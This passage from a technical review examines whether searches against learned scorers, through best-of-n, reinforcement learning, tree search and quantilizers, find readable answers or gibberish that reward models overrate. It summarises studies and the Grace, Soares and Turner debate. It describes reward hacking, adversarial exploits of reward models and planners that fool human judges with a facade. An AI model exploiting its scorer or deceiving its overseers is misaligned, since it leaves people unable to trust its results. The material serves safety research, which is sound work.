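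Voting also hides any gibberish, because an unreadable sample usually has no final answer to count and so can't win, however high its reward. Faria and Smith don't report fluency, but every ending comes from the base model, so there is little reason to expect many unreadable samples.

### Reinforcement learning from a readable start

Reinforcement learning can also search for high scores without a reward model's gradients. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used it to find bad answers that a reward model overrates. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write answers that one reward model, the target, scored above the base model's usual level and a second reward model scored very low. Once an answer passed the target's threshold, its training reward was

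$$r_{\text{target}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{second}},$$

with λ set to 8, 10 or 12. A low score from the second reward model therefore counted for much more than a high score from the target.

This objective has no KL penalty and may even favor gibberish, since a reward model usually scores gibberish low unless it has been specifically fooled. Yet most of the exploits were readable. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to text without punctuation. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle.

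Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method and target without knowing which method produced them. They preferred the answer with the lower reward in 100% of pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nemotron model and 79% for the larger one. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained language models in the usual way for three times as long as was useful. The reward models then scored the worse answer higher in only 18% to 24% of pairs, and many of the answers were good apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

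In their most successful search, Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with no KL penalty, but they scrambled its tokens before scoring, and the search ended in complete gibberish. The contrast suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. Starting from readable text makes gibberish less likely, but the Nemotron exploit shows that training can still produce some.

The two experiments also differed in their target reward models and objectives. Zhang and colleagues sought the highest score, while Bukharin and colleagues sought disagreement between two reward models. The second objective provides less incentive to keep raising the target's score once it has passed the threshold.

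Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the exploits to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. The retrained reward models may still overrate gibberish that a search starting from readable text would never produce.

### Image classifiers and image generators

Researchers had seen a similar contrast in images years earlier. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They found images that people could not recognize at all but that the classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence, such as static labeled as a lion. Gradient ascent produced such images, but gradients were not necessary, since evolutionary algorithms, which change images at random and keep those that score well, produced them too.

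*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes a search that uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search changes the code instead of changing the pixels directly. At each step, the generator produces a picture, a classifier scores it, and the gradient of the score, computed back through both networks, is used to update the code. People could easily interpret the resulting pictures.

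The search can return only pictures that the generator can produce. If the code has 4,000 numbers and the picture has 150,000 pixel values, almost every possible picture can't be produced, including nearly all static. Unlike a language model, the generator therefore sets a hard limit on which outputs are possible. An extreme code may still produce a distorted picture.

The two image studies separate the effect of using gradients from the effect of leaving the search unrestricted better than most of the text experiments do. Searches without a generator found unrecognizable images whether or not they used gradients, while a gradient search with a generator found recognizable ones. But the studies had different aims, since the first tried to fool classifiers and the second tried to show what their neurons respond to. A classifier's confidence, unlike a reward model's score, is also not a prediction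 of what people prefer.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) later used reward models for images in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They drew 16, 64 or 256 pictures for each prompt from the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 and kept the one with the highest score. They also fine-tuned the generator on the same scores, using either reinforcement learning or training on the ten best of 100 pictures for each prompt.

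With the scoring model BLIP-2, the chosen pictures got worse as n grew. BLIP-2's scores were unreliable. On prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, it scored a good picture above a bad one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 73% for PickScore, a model trained on human preferences. The other scoring models mostly chose better pictures, but some of these showed objects cut off at the edge or looked less realistic at larger n.

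Fine-tuning for too long made pictures less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Even when Kim and colleagues stopped earlier, some pictures had missing objects, extra objects or the wrong number of objects, much as readable text can still be wrong.

Kim and colleagues also developed a better-calibrated score, which compares a picture's reward for the real prompt with its rewards for similar but different prompts. Reinforcement learning on this score greatly improved how well pictures matched their prompts, according to human raters, but made the pictures look worse. They suspect this happened because the people who supplied the labels for tuning the score had judged mainly the match to the prompt.

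This study doesn't test what happens without a generator, because even the fine-tuned models started from Stable Diffusion and were trained with a penalty for moving away from it. It also doesn't compare the methods at equal computation or equal scores. Best-of-n was tested on 90 prompts, and fine-tuning on only 30 of them.

### What a cleaner test would need

For text, the closest comparison is between GGRO and the search by Zhang and colleagues, because both used the same Skywork reward model. GGRO followed the reward model's gradients and still answered 94% of science questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on scrambled text and found gibberish without those gradients. This is good evidence that using gradients doesn't determine whether the result is readable. But GGRO tried at most eight versions of each segment, while Zhang and colleagues trained a language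 model on 10,000 prompts, so GGRO might find more gibberish if it searched as hard.

Yuan and colleagues came closest to removing the restriction while leaving the rest of the search unchanged. When they dropped the log-probability term from SEA, harmful answers rose from 5.6% to 12.7%, and the average reward fell from −5.61 to −6.46. If the term had been keeping the search away from high-scoring gibberish, removing it should have raised the reward. However, SEA still allowed only the base model's ten most probable tokens at each position and had the base model rewrite the answer, so most of the restriction remained.

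Starting from random noise slightly lowered the share of harmful answers on the harmful requests, to 4.0%, but it also lowered the share of truthful answers on questions about common misconceptions from 78% to 70%. So the starting point affected the result even with the other restrictions in place.

A cleaner test would run the same gradient search twice on one reward model, with the same starting text and amount of computation, but with the log-probability term in only one run. Neither run would limit the choice of tokens or rewrite the answer. Reporting the reward and base-model probability of both results, and of the best of a large set of samples, would show how much of the readability comes from the log-probability term and how much the term lowers the reward.

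## Tree search: how step-by-step selection multiplies reach

Best-of-n selects once, among finished answers, while tree search selects many times as the base model writes. At each step, the base model proposes several continuations of the text so far, a scorer rates them, and the search extends only the best. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, or beams, after every step. The scorer is often a process reward model, which rates the steps of an unfinished answer.

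Tree search selects repeatedly, so it can return strings that are far too improbable for best-of-n to find. Whether it can reach gibberish depends on how large the steps are and how the scorer rates partial text.

### Why the factors multiply

Suppose a search keeps one partial answer at a time and draws k continuations at each of T steps.

1. The search can choose a continuation only if it is among the k draws. By the np bound, the chance of that is at most k times the continuation's probability under the base model, given the text so far.
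2. The chance of choosing every continuation in a string y is at most the product of these T limits.
3. The T conditional probabilities multiply to the base model's probability for the whole string, and the T factors of k multiply to $k^T$.

$$\Pr(\text{search returns } y) \;\le\; k^T\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Keeping b beams instead of one raises the limit by at most another factor of b. Best-of-n with kT whole answers can make a string at most kT times more probable, and those answers contain T times as much text as the search's kT continuations. With the same amount of text as the search, best-of-n can sample only k answers, so its limit is a factor of k, compared with $k^T$ for the search.

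*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in terms of coverage, which here means the largest ratio of an output's probability under the desired distribution to its probability under the base model. If this ratio is at most 2 at every step, it can still reach $2^H$ for an answer of H steps, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred steps.

A search with four beams, four continuations per beam and 24 reasoning steps draws 384 continuations in all. Choosing among four continuations at each step can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to $4^{24}$, about 280 trillion, or 33 nats, and the four beams could add 1.4 nats. Choosing among 384 whole answers gains at most 6 nats, and choosing among 16, which contain as much text as the search, gains at most 2.8. Yet 33 nats would offset the improbability of only about three tokens of the 133-token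 string that Kwa and colleagues found, so this search has practically no chance of returning it.

A search that selects one token at a time could feasibly find that string. Each token in the string has a surprisal of about 10 nats under Llama, so it turns up about once in 24,000 draws. If the scorer identified the right token whenever it appeared, the search would need about 24,000 draws per token on average, or 3 million in all. That is as much text as 24,000 whole answers, whereas best-of-n would need about $10^{582}$ whole answers.

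This calculation treats all 133 tokens as equally improbable. The search would need more draws if their probabilities varied, or if it couldn't tell when to stop drawing for each token. With exactly 24,000 draws per token, it would miss the right token at over a third of the positions. To have an even chance of getting all 133 right, it would need about 125,000 draws per token, or 17 million in all.

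With so many draws, sampling is no longer worthwhile. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so trying every token at each of 133 positions takes only 4.3 million scores. A search that does this is unrestricted because it ignores the base model's probabilities. It isn't exhaustive, because it keeps only a few partial answers at each position. It will find the highest-scoring string only if every partial version of that string scores high enough to be kept.

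Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrated this multiplication with a small language model trained to write balanced brackets, such as "[()]". They gave the model an unusual opening that it completed correctly 2.8% of the time, and used a separately trained scorer to choose among 32 candidates for each block of tokens. They varied the block length but kept the amount of generated text the same.

| Tokens per block | Accuracy | Different right answers found |
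|---|---|---|
| 16 (nearly the whole answer) | 58.4% | 130 |
| 8 | 89.9% | 70 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 25 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.6% | 1 |

A set of 32 whole answers contains a correct one about 60% of the time, so best-of-32 could not have exceeded that rate even with a perfect scorer. Selecting twice instead of once was enough to reach 90%. With one-token blocks, the search kept returning the same correct answer.

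### Paragraphs and single tokens

The factor $k^T$ applies to one particular string. If each step is a paragraph, the limit for gibberish as a whole is much tighter. The search can't extend unreadable text until the base model has written a first unreadable paragraph after readable ones. If the chance of that is at most q per draw, the chance of it happening in 384 draws is at most 384q. For example, if q were one in 100,000 (an invented figure), the limit would be about 0.4%.

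The argument has a gap, because text can get worse gradually. Each paragraph could be slightly stranger than the last, and the base model would tend to continue in the same style. But each selection can still only pick text that the base model is fairly likely to write next.

This limit does little when each step is one token, because an odd token isn't gibberish by itself and odd tokens are easy to draw. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that tokens with a probability below 0.0009 together held 6% of the total on average. If that share were the same at every position, 150 draws per token would give a 99% chance of drawing at least one such token at each of 133 positions. A search could then build a string entirely from these tokens with about 20,000 token draws, whereas sampling whole answers would practically never produce one.

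Real positions vary a lot. In the middle of a word, for instance, one token may have nearly all the probability. Still, a token-level search with a modest budget can assemble unreadable text. Whether it does depends on the scorer.

### Scores that lead the way

Suppose the scorer gave each partial answer the highest final score that any completion of it could reach. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search over every possible token would then find the highest-scoring string, even with a single beam. If the reward model overrates some gibberish enough, that string would be gibberish. But computing these scores would require searching through all the completions, which is the problem the search was supposed to solve.

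Developers often train process reward models to predict the average outcome when the base model finishes a partial answer. Accurate predictions steer the search away from improbable gibberish, because a completion that the base model would write once in $10^{100}$ tries adds practically nothing to the average, however highly the reward model scores it.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a search guided by such averages misses the best answer. Answers are strings of 0s and 1s, all equally probable under the base model. With strings of 40 digits, the rewards are as follows:

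- An answer that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last 20 digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.
- An answer that starts with 1 always gets a reward of about two in a million.

Halfway through, partial answers that start with 0 have an average reward of about one millionth, half that of the others. Beam search drops all the partial answers that start with 0, even with half a million beams, and ends with a reward of two millionths. Sampling answers in proportion to their reward would give an average reward of at least one third.

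High-scoring gibberish could be hidden in the same way, like the strings of Zhang and colleagues that scored well only near their full length.

Real process reward models also make mistakes, which could lead a search to strange text. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) notes that these models often score outputs inaccurately when the outputs come from a different language model than the one whose outputs they were trained on. In a tree search, these errors affect which partial answers the search keeps as well as which finished answer it selects.

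### Searches over reasoning steps

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with steps about a paragraph long. They tested three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including math, medicine and logic. With a beam width of k, the search extended each of k partial answers in k ways and kept the best k, for at most 24 steps. The widest search had four beams, as in the 33-nat example. Wider searches would have taken too long, since a single run on one subject already took about a week on one GPU.

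They compared two scorers, a process reward model that estimated whether the latest step was correct and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the language model that wrote it. Lower perplexity counted as better.

| Language model | Perplexity: one sample per step | Perplexity: four beams | Process reward model: one sample per step | Process reward model: four beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
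| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The process reward model improved accuracy by up to 8.9 points, while perplexity lowered it by up to 5.4.

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of noise in the scores. Suppose that a pool of n candidates contains one right continuation, whose true quality is Δ higher than that of the wrong ones. The scorer adds a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to each. The largest error among the n − 1 wrong candidates is then roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Setting this equal to Δ gives their formula for the largest useful pool:

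$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A slightly better scorer supports a much wider search. The largest useful pool has fewer than three candidates if Δ equals σ, 16 if Δ is 2.33 times σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. Four beams with four continuations each produce 16 candidates.

The experiment doesn't test the formula closely, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. The formula also can't account for the losses. If the right candidate has a higher average score and all the errors have the same spread, it is more likely to win than any particular wrong one, so choosing by score can't be worse than choosing at random. Perplexity must therefore have systematically favored wrong continuations, or the scores of wrong ones must have varied more, as Yano and colleagues found for finished answers.

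The losses could also be partly chance, since the standard error for Llama with four beams was 3.4 points, but other models show the same pattern. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search that keeps the most probable partial answers. It used eight open models, with up to 235 billion parameters, on competition math and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell or stayed flat as the beam widened. For two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, it dropped sharply with more than two beams.

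Neither study reports how readable the answers were. A search that favors probable text should not produce improbable gibberish, though it could produce repetitive loops. The search guided by the process reward model could have produced stranger text, but accuracy rose for all three language models, which suggests that it mostly did not.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) allowed much greater reach in an earlier study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They ran beam search on competition math problems, using Google's PaLM 2 as the base model and a process reward model trained on average outcomes. At the largest budget, one version kept 16 partial solutions and drew 16 continuations of each, for up to 40 steps. A solution that used all 40 steps could gain up to 114 nats, which best-of-n would need about $10^{49}$ samples to match.

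Beam search clearly beat best-of-n with small budgets but often did worse with large ones. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search stayed ahead. Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is already mostly right about easy problems, so further selection mainly amplifies its mistakes, while on harder problems the search helps find right answers that the base model rarely writes.

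Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which has the base model write a few more steps from each candidate before the scorer rates it. It generally did worst for a given compute budget, partly because the extra steps use up computation. They think it also exploits the scorer's errors more.

Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added little, and others were only one or two steps long, but none of the failures they describe is gibberish. Repetition can be quite probable under a language model, so the search may have found these flaws long before it came near random tokens. Their method for choosing the final answer added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so it could also have hidden some gibberish, as voting does.

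How they trained the scorer mattered too. They first tried a process reward model trained on a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions, and even best-of-n easily exploited its errors. They suspected this happened because PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score answers to open-ended medical and science questions against a list of criteria. They report that both beam search and best-of-n improved the answers.

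### Searches over single tokens

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) ran beam search one token at a time on models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The change in each token's log probability, multiplied by a constant β, serves as an implicit reward.

They show that finding the most probable string under such a model amounts to maximizing the reward plus β times the string's log probability under the original model. So this search penalizes improbable text, even though it works with single tokens.

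Rafailov and colleagues used a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize 256 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries that people had preferred. Beam search with five beams raised the model's win rate by 10% to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers see this as a sign of overoptimization.

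Without such a penalty, token-level search may well produce broken text. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search for answers that a reward model misjudges. The search uses the reward to choose each token from the language model's top-ranked ones. According to the paper, minimizing the reward directly may make the answers incoherent, so the method adds a term that favors likely tokens.

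Improbable tokens can also make a search less efficient. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that estimates each token's probability from how often it appears in N draws, and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. A token that appears once gets an estimate of 1/N, even if its true probability is far lower. Many such tokens can push the right one out of the beam.

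In the worst case, the number of draws the search needs therefore grows with the square of the coverage. Suppose the right token has a probability of one in 50 at every step. With 156 draws, it turns up at any given step about 96% of the time, yet the search can still lose the right answer at least half the time. If the search drops tokens that turn up too rarely, the number of draws it needs grows almost in proportion to the coverage instead. This result assumes that the right answer is more probable than its rivals at every length.

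Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small language model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 ordinary samples avoided it for all 32 tokens. Token-level selection, which checked each token as the model wrote it, made such sentences easy to produce, but one of them was about "two hamburgars". The model had already written most of the word when it reached the "e" in the correct spelling.

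No published tree search guided by a reward model seems to have ended in gibberish, at any step size. Searches over whole reasoning steps returned answers that were wrong, repetitive or too short. Token-level searches returned overlong summaries and misspelled words. All of these token-level searches used the base model's probabilities to propose, filter or score tokens, so none was unrestricted.

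Zhang and colleagues got gibberish from reinforcement learning, not tree search. A direct test of tree search would build text from left to right, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step and selecting by reward alone.

### Small errors and backtracking

A scorer that is slightly wrong at each step can be badly wrong over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with strings of the letters "a", "b" and "c", all equally probable under the base model. The aim is to sample evenly from the strings that contain no "c". The scorer is exact, except that it overrates every partial string ending in "a" by a fraction ε. At each step, the method picks a letter with probability proportional to the base probability times the score.

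With ε = 0.1, it picks the letter a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 400 letters, the expected number of a's is 210 instead of 200, an excess of one standard deviation. In a string of 10,000 letters, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, and the result almost never looks like a proper sample. The distance from the right distribution grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ for a string of length H, until it reaches a maximum.

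Their remedy, called VGB, is to let the search go back. At each point it does one of three things:

- With probability one half, it stays where it is.
- It may add a continuation, with a weight equal to the base model's probability for that continuation times the new partial answer's score.
- It may delete the last step, with a weight equal to the current partial answer's score.

If the scorer overrates a partial answer, the search becomes too likely both to enter it and to leave it, and these effects cancel in the long run. If the scores of finished answers are exact and those of partial answers are off by no more than a constant factor, the finished answers approach the intended distribution, and the time required grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

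Backtracking also helps when the scores drop only some time after a mistake. In the bracket experiment, choosing one token at a time without backtracking often went wrong by the eighth of 17 tokens, and the scores dropped soon afterward. This method completed 58% of the strings correctly. VGB, which backtracks, completed 93%, but took about 390 steps per string instead of 17. It also found 137 different correct strings, while the search that always kept the best of 32 tokens found only one. In the experiment without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini generally rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

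Unlike adding candidates to an ordinary beam search, running VGB for longer does not weaken the base model's influence, because VGB, like QAlign, targets a fixed distribution. But that distribution can favor gibberish if the weight on the reward is large enough.

### Move probabilities in game-playing programs

Game-playing programs combine tree search with a network that proposes likely moves, much as a base model proposes likely text. MuZero, which matched the strongest earlier program at Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead using a learned model of the game instead of the rules. It simulates many lines of play, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, each simulation follows the tree down to a new position, estimates that position's value and passes the estimate back up the path.

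At each position in the tree, MuZero explores the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here Q(a) is the move's estimated value, π(a) is its probability under the policy network, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly.

A low probability can delay a move for a long time, but it does not rule the move out. Suppose the favorite has an estimated value of 0.5 and its only rival, still untried, counts as 0. The search first tries the rival after about 30 simulations if the rival's probability is 10%, and after about 44,000 if it is 0.1%.

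In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without these probabilities. They trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predictions with the actual rewards from sequences of moves. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. The model had learned from MuZero's own games, so it had seen few such sequences.

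They then had MuZero plan with all moves equally probable. This search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search using the game's true rules.

The search with the true rules is an important control because removing the move probabilities makes any search less efficient, even one that judges every position correctly. In the pole and landing tasks, removing them hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true rules, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. In the pole task, He, Moerland and colleagues also checked the simulated lines of play directly. Those guided by the policy network stayed closer to the moves it rated likely and had smaller prediction errors.

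This is close to the explanation for readable samples, that a learned scorer is most reliable on what the base model usually writes. But the errors in this test came from the learned model of the game, because the experimenters had replaced MuZero's value network with random play. In a text search, the result of adding a token is known exactly, so there is no need for such a model and all the errors come from the scorer. Also, a badly misjudged line of play leads to a losing move, which is more like a wrong answer than gibberish.

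## Arguments: do planning systems resemble samplers or maximizers?

MuZero plans moves in games, but future AI systems may plan in the real world, where a plan with an undeserved high score could do serious harm. People who study this risk disagree about whether such systems will choose plans roughly the way best-of-n chooses answers or the way an unrestricted search does.

### Ordinary faces and the most face-like image

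Yudkowsky (2009) argued that human values are fragile. If a description of what people want left out their dislike of boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever do. Grace recalls one bad failure from a website of generated portraits, a face of neon green goo. Grace thinks an AI that learned Grace's values as well as generators have learned faces could plausibly carry them out better than Grace does.

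The argument is about the small errors that remain after training on many examples. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goals during training, because its real goals could be almost anything.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied that an AI can certainly work out what a face is, but that if asked for the most face-like thing possible, it would produce something that does not look much like a human face. He said this was one of many objections, and also questioned whether anyone could make an AI pursue a human concept at all.

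In the discussion under Grace's essay, a machine learning researcher thought the phrase "most face-like" was confused. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The numbers follow bell curves centered on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The researcher tried this list with a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA and got an ordinary face.

A commenter who defended Soares answered that an AI optimizing for some quality needs the example with the most of that quality, not the most probable example. Someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one, which would be a single word or, with a correction for length, the same word repeated over and over.

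The essay example shows that the most probable output can be much worse than a typical sample, so the StyleGAN test provides little evidence about what a search for the highest score would find. The image experiments support Soares on that question, because searches that maximized a classifier's confidence found unrecognizable pictures unless a generator restricted the search.

Grace's defenders reasonably replied that nobody makes pictures of faces that way. One of them described a planner modeled on diffusion, a common method of image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic picture remains. A second network can steer this process toward a prompt. A planner could likewise combine a model that generates realistic futures with a scorer that steers it toward good ones.

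Soares's defender agreed that the generator keeps the pictures realistic, but said it does so by giving up some quality for typicality. With faces, little quality is lost because faces are common in the training pictures. The defender predicted that if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of picture except faces, then steered by a face classifier, it would produce nightmarish faces or make good ones very hard to get. This was only a prediction, but the experiment looks feasible. The defender expected a much greater loss with plans, because many good futures would look strange to people today and a planner held close to familiar plans can't do much that is new.

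The advocate of diffusion planning replied that the generator could keep learning from its own plans, which would make new kinds of plans typical. That might well work, but it would weaken the protection. If a model learns to reproduce the results of best-of-100 exactly and then serves as the base model for the next round, each round can make a plan up to 100 times more probable. After five rounds, a plan can be up to $100^5$, or ten billion, times more probable than it was at the start.

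### What a scorer has to withstand

Learning what typical good outcomes look like is easier than building a scorer that stays accurate on whatever a search finds. The commenter defending Soares thought planning requires such a scorer, and argued that a plan could fool even perfectly diligent human judges by building a convincing façade instead of doing the job. To rely on the judges for a difficult task, fooling them must be at least as hard as doing the work.

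Another commenter pointed out that StyleGAN was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its pictures from real photographs, and that both networks kept improving. The commenter predicted that if the second network stopped learning while the generator continued, the faces would turn strange. A planner could go wrong in the same way if it kept training against a scorer after people stopped supplying new judgments. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization when training against a fixed reward model, which partly supports this, though overoptimization need not produce gibberish.

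One reader objected that all this missed Grace's point that learned models don't leave out anything important. Grace had not claimed that a scorer could stay reliable under a determined search, and the reader doubted that alignment requires such a scorer. Another reader thought that an advanced AI would obviously learn what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

### Turner's case against searching every plan

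Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, agrees that a system that searches all possible plans for the highest score will find plans that exploit the scorer's errors, but denies that capable agents have to work this way.

The first half of the case rests on the optimizer's curse. When an agent picks the highest-rated of many options, the winner's rating tends to be too high, and more options make the problem worse. If the options include every possible plan, almost any scorer will overrate some of them. Turner thinks this holds even for simple goals, such as making diamonds or planting flowers, and is about 95% confident that nobody will train a scorer that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural."

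Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first both versions behave well. But the boy who cares about ratings gradually learns the flaws in his mother's judgment. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the teacher rate slightly too high. Later he discovers that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her judgment gives a rating of 10,000,000 instead of the usual 8 or 9.

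The time near the gym teacher resembles a readable but wrong answer, and the scribbles resemble gibberish. The boy who cares about working hard also evaluates plans with flawed judgment, but he has no reason to look for plans that exploit the flaws. Turner thinks people mostly plan like this. Someone choosing among three research projects may underrate one because of a bad mood, but that mistake is rarely disastrous.

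Turner expects little trouble when an agent has only a few simple actions to choose from. Consistent with this, Christian and colleagues found that the highest-scoring single tokens were sensible, while Zhang and colleagues found gibberish among much longer strings.

Grace has separate reasons to doubt that future systems will be maximizers. Exact maximization takes more computation than any real system has. Users would also avoid systems that do damage whenever the stated goal is slightly wrong, much as employers often prefer workers who follow rules to workers who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to favor systems that achieve much of what users want with tolerable side effects. These systems would still probably be more goal-directed than is best for society, because people other than the users bear some of the harm.

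### The case that better planning leads there anyway

Turner's opponents point to programs that plan much as MuZero does, using a tree search to pick the action that leads to the best-rated outcome. If the network that rates outcomes overrates a harmful one, a stronger search is more likely to find it. This can happen even if nobody designed the program to look for flaws, because it picks the plan with the highest rating, whether or not that rating is accurate.

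Turner's supporters answer that a capable agent also chooses what to think about. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will have learned to study geology and improve its methods, because such thoughts led to diamonds before. It has no similar reason to examine its own concept of a diamond for loopholes. Opponents reply that the agent could find a loophole without recognizing it as one. Suppose it moves to a new environment where it can make an imitation that is easier to produce than a diamond and that fits its concept of one. An ordinary search for easier ways to make diamonds would then find the imitation, and training could not have corrected the mistake because the imitation was impossible to make during training. A supporter of Turner responded that the agent could search in that direction, but that nobody had shown it would.

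Another critic thought Turner held the two designs to different standards. A perfect scorer is unrealistic, the critic argued, but so is an agent with exactly the right values, and one with wrong values might fight people for resources. Turner replied that values can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster, whereas a small flaw in a scorer is enough to cause one if an agent searches for it.

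Turner objects to agents whose goal is a high score, but accepts using a scorer during training. The experiments on language models complicate this position, since training is itself a search for high scores. The small model that Kwa and colleagues trained came to fill its answers with "the", although nothing suggests that it planned to exploit the reward. So training may search for a scorer's errors even if the trained agent does not.

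### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an agent that lies between a sampler and a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it under the name "quantilizer". It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the score the agent expects from them.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together have probability q under γ.
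4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 1 this is plain imitation, and as q approaches zero it becomes maximization over everything the base distribution can produce.

Suppose each action a does some harm c(a) that the score leaves out, and that this harm is never negative. Step 4 divides the probability of each remaining action by q, and all other actions get zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets only part of this.) As Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states exactly, no action's probability Q(a) can then exceed γ(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

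$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore does at most 100 times as much expected harm as its base distribution, however bad the score is. Best-of-n can't make any action more than n times as probable, so by the same proof, with n in place of 1/q, its expected harm is at most n times that of the base model.

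A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. The best of 100 samples falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, because all 100 draws can miss it, while a 1% quantilizer always picks from the top 1%. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm as the quantilizer achieves a higher expected score.

### A rare disaster

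MIRI gives the example of an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its base distribution imitates human traders, whose plans earn profits that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in a million would crash the market and do 10,000 units of harm. The score measures only profit, and it ranks the crash above every other plan. This example leaves out the profit from the crash itself.

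| Procedure | Chance of a crash | Average profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate traders | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Best of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.54 | 0.1 | 1.44 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.51 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 3.96 | 100 | −96 |
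| Best of 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.85 | 99.5 | −96 |
| Maximizer | Certain | – | 10,000 | −10,000 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds about as much harm as profit. Beyond that, profit grows slowly while expected harm grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the top fraction being sampled. The right q depends on how common and how bad the disaster is, and a designer who knew both could include them in the score.

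### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution does little hidden harm on average. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

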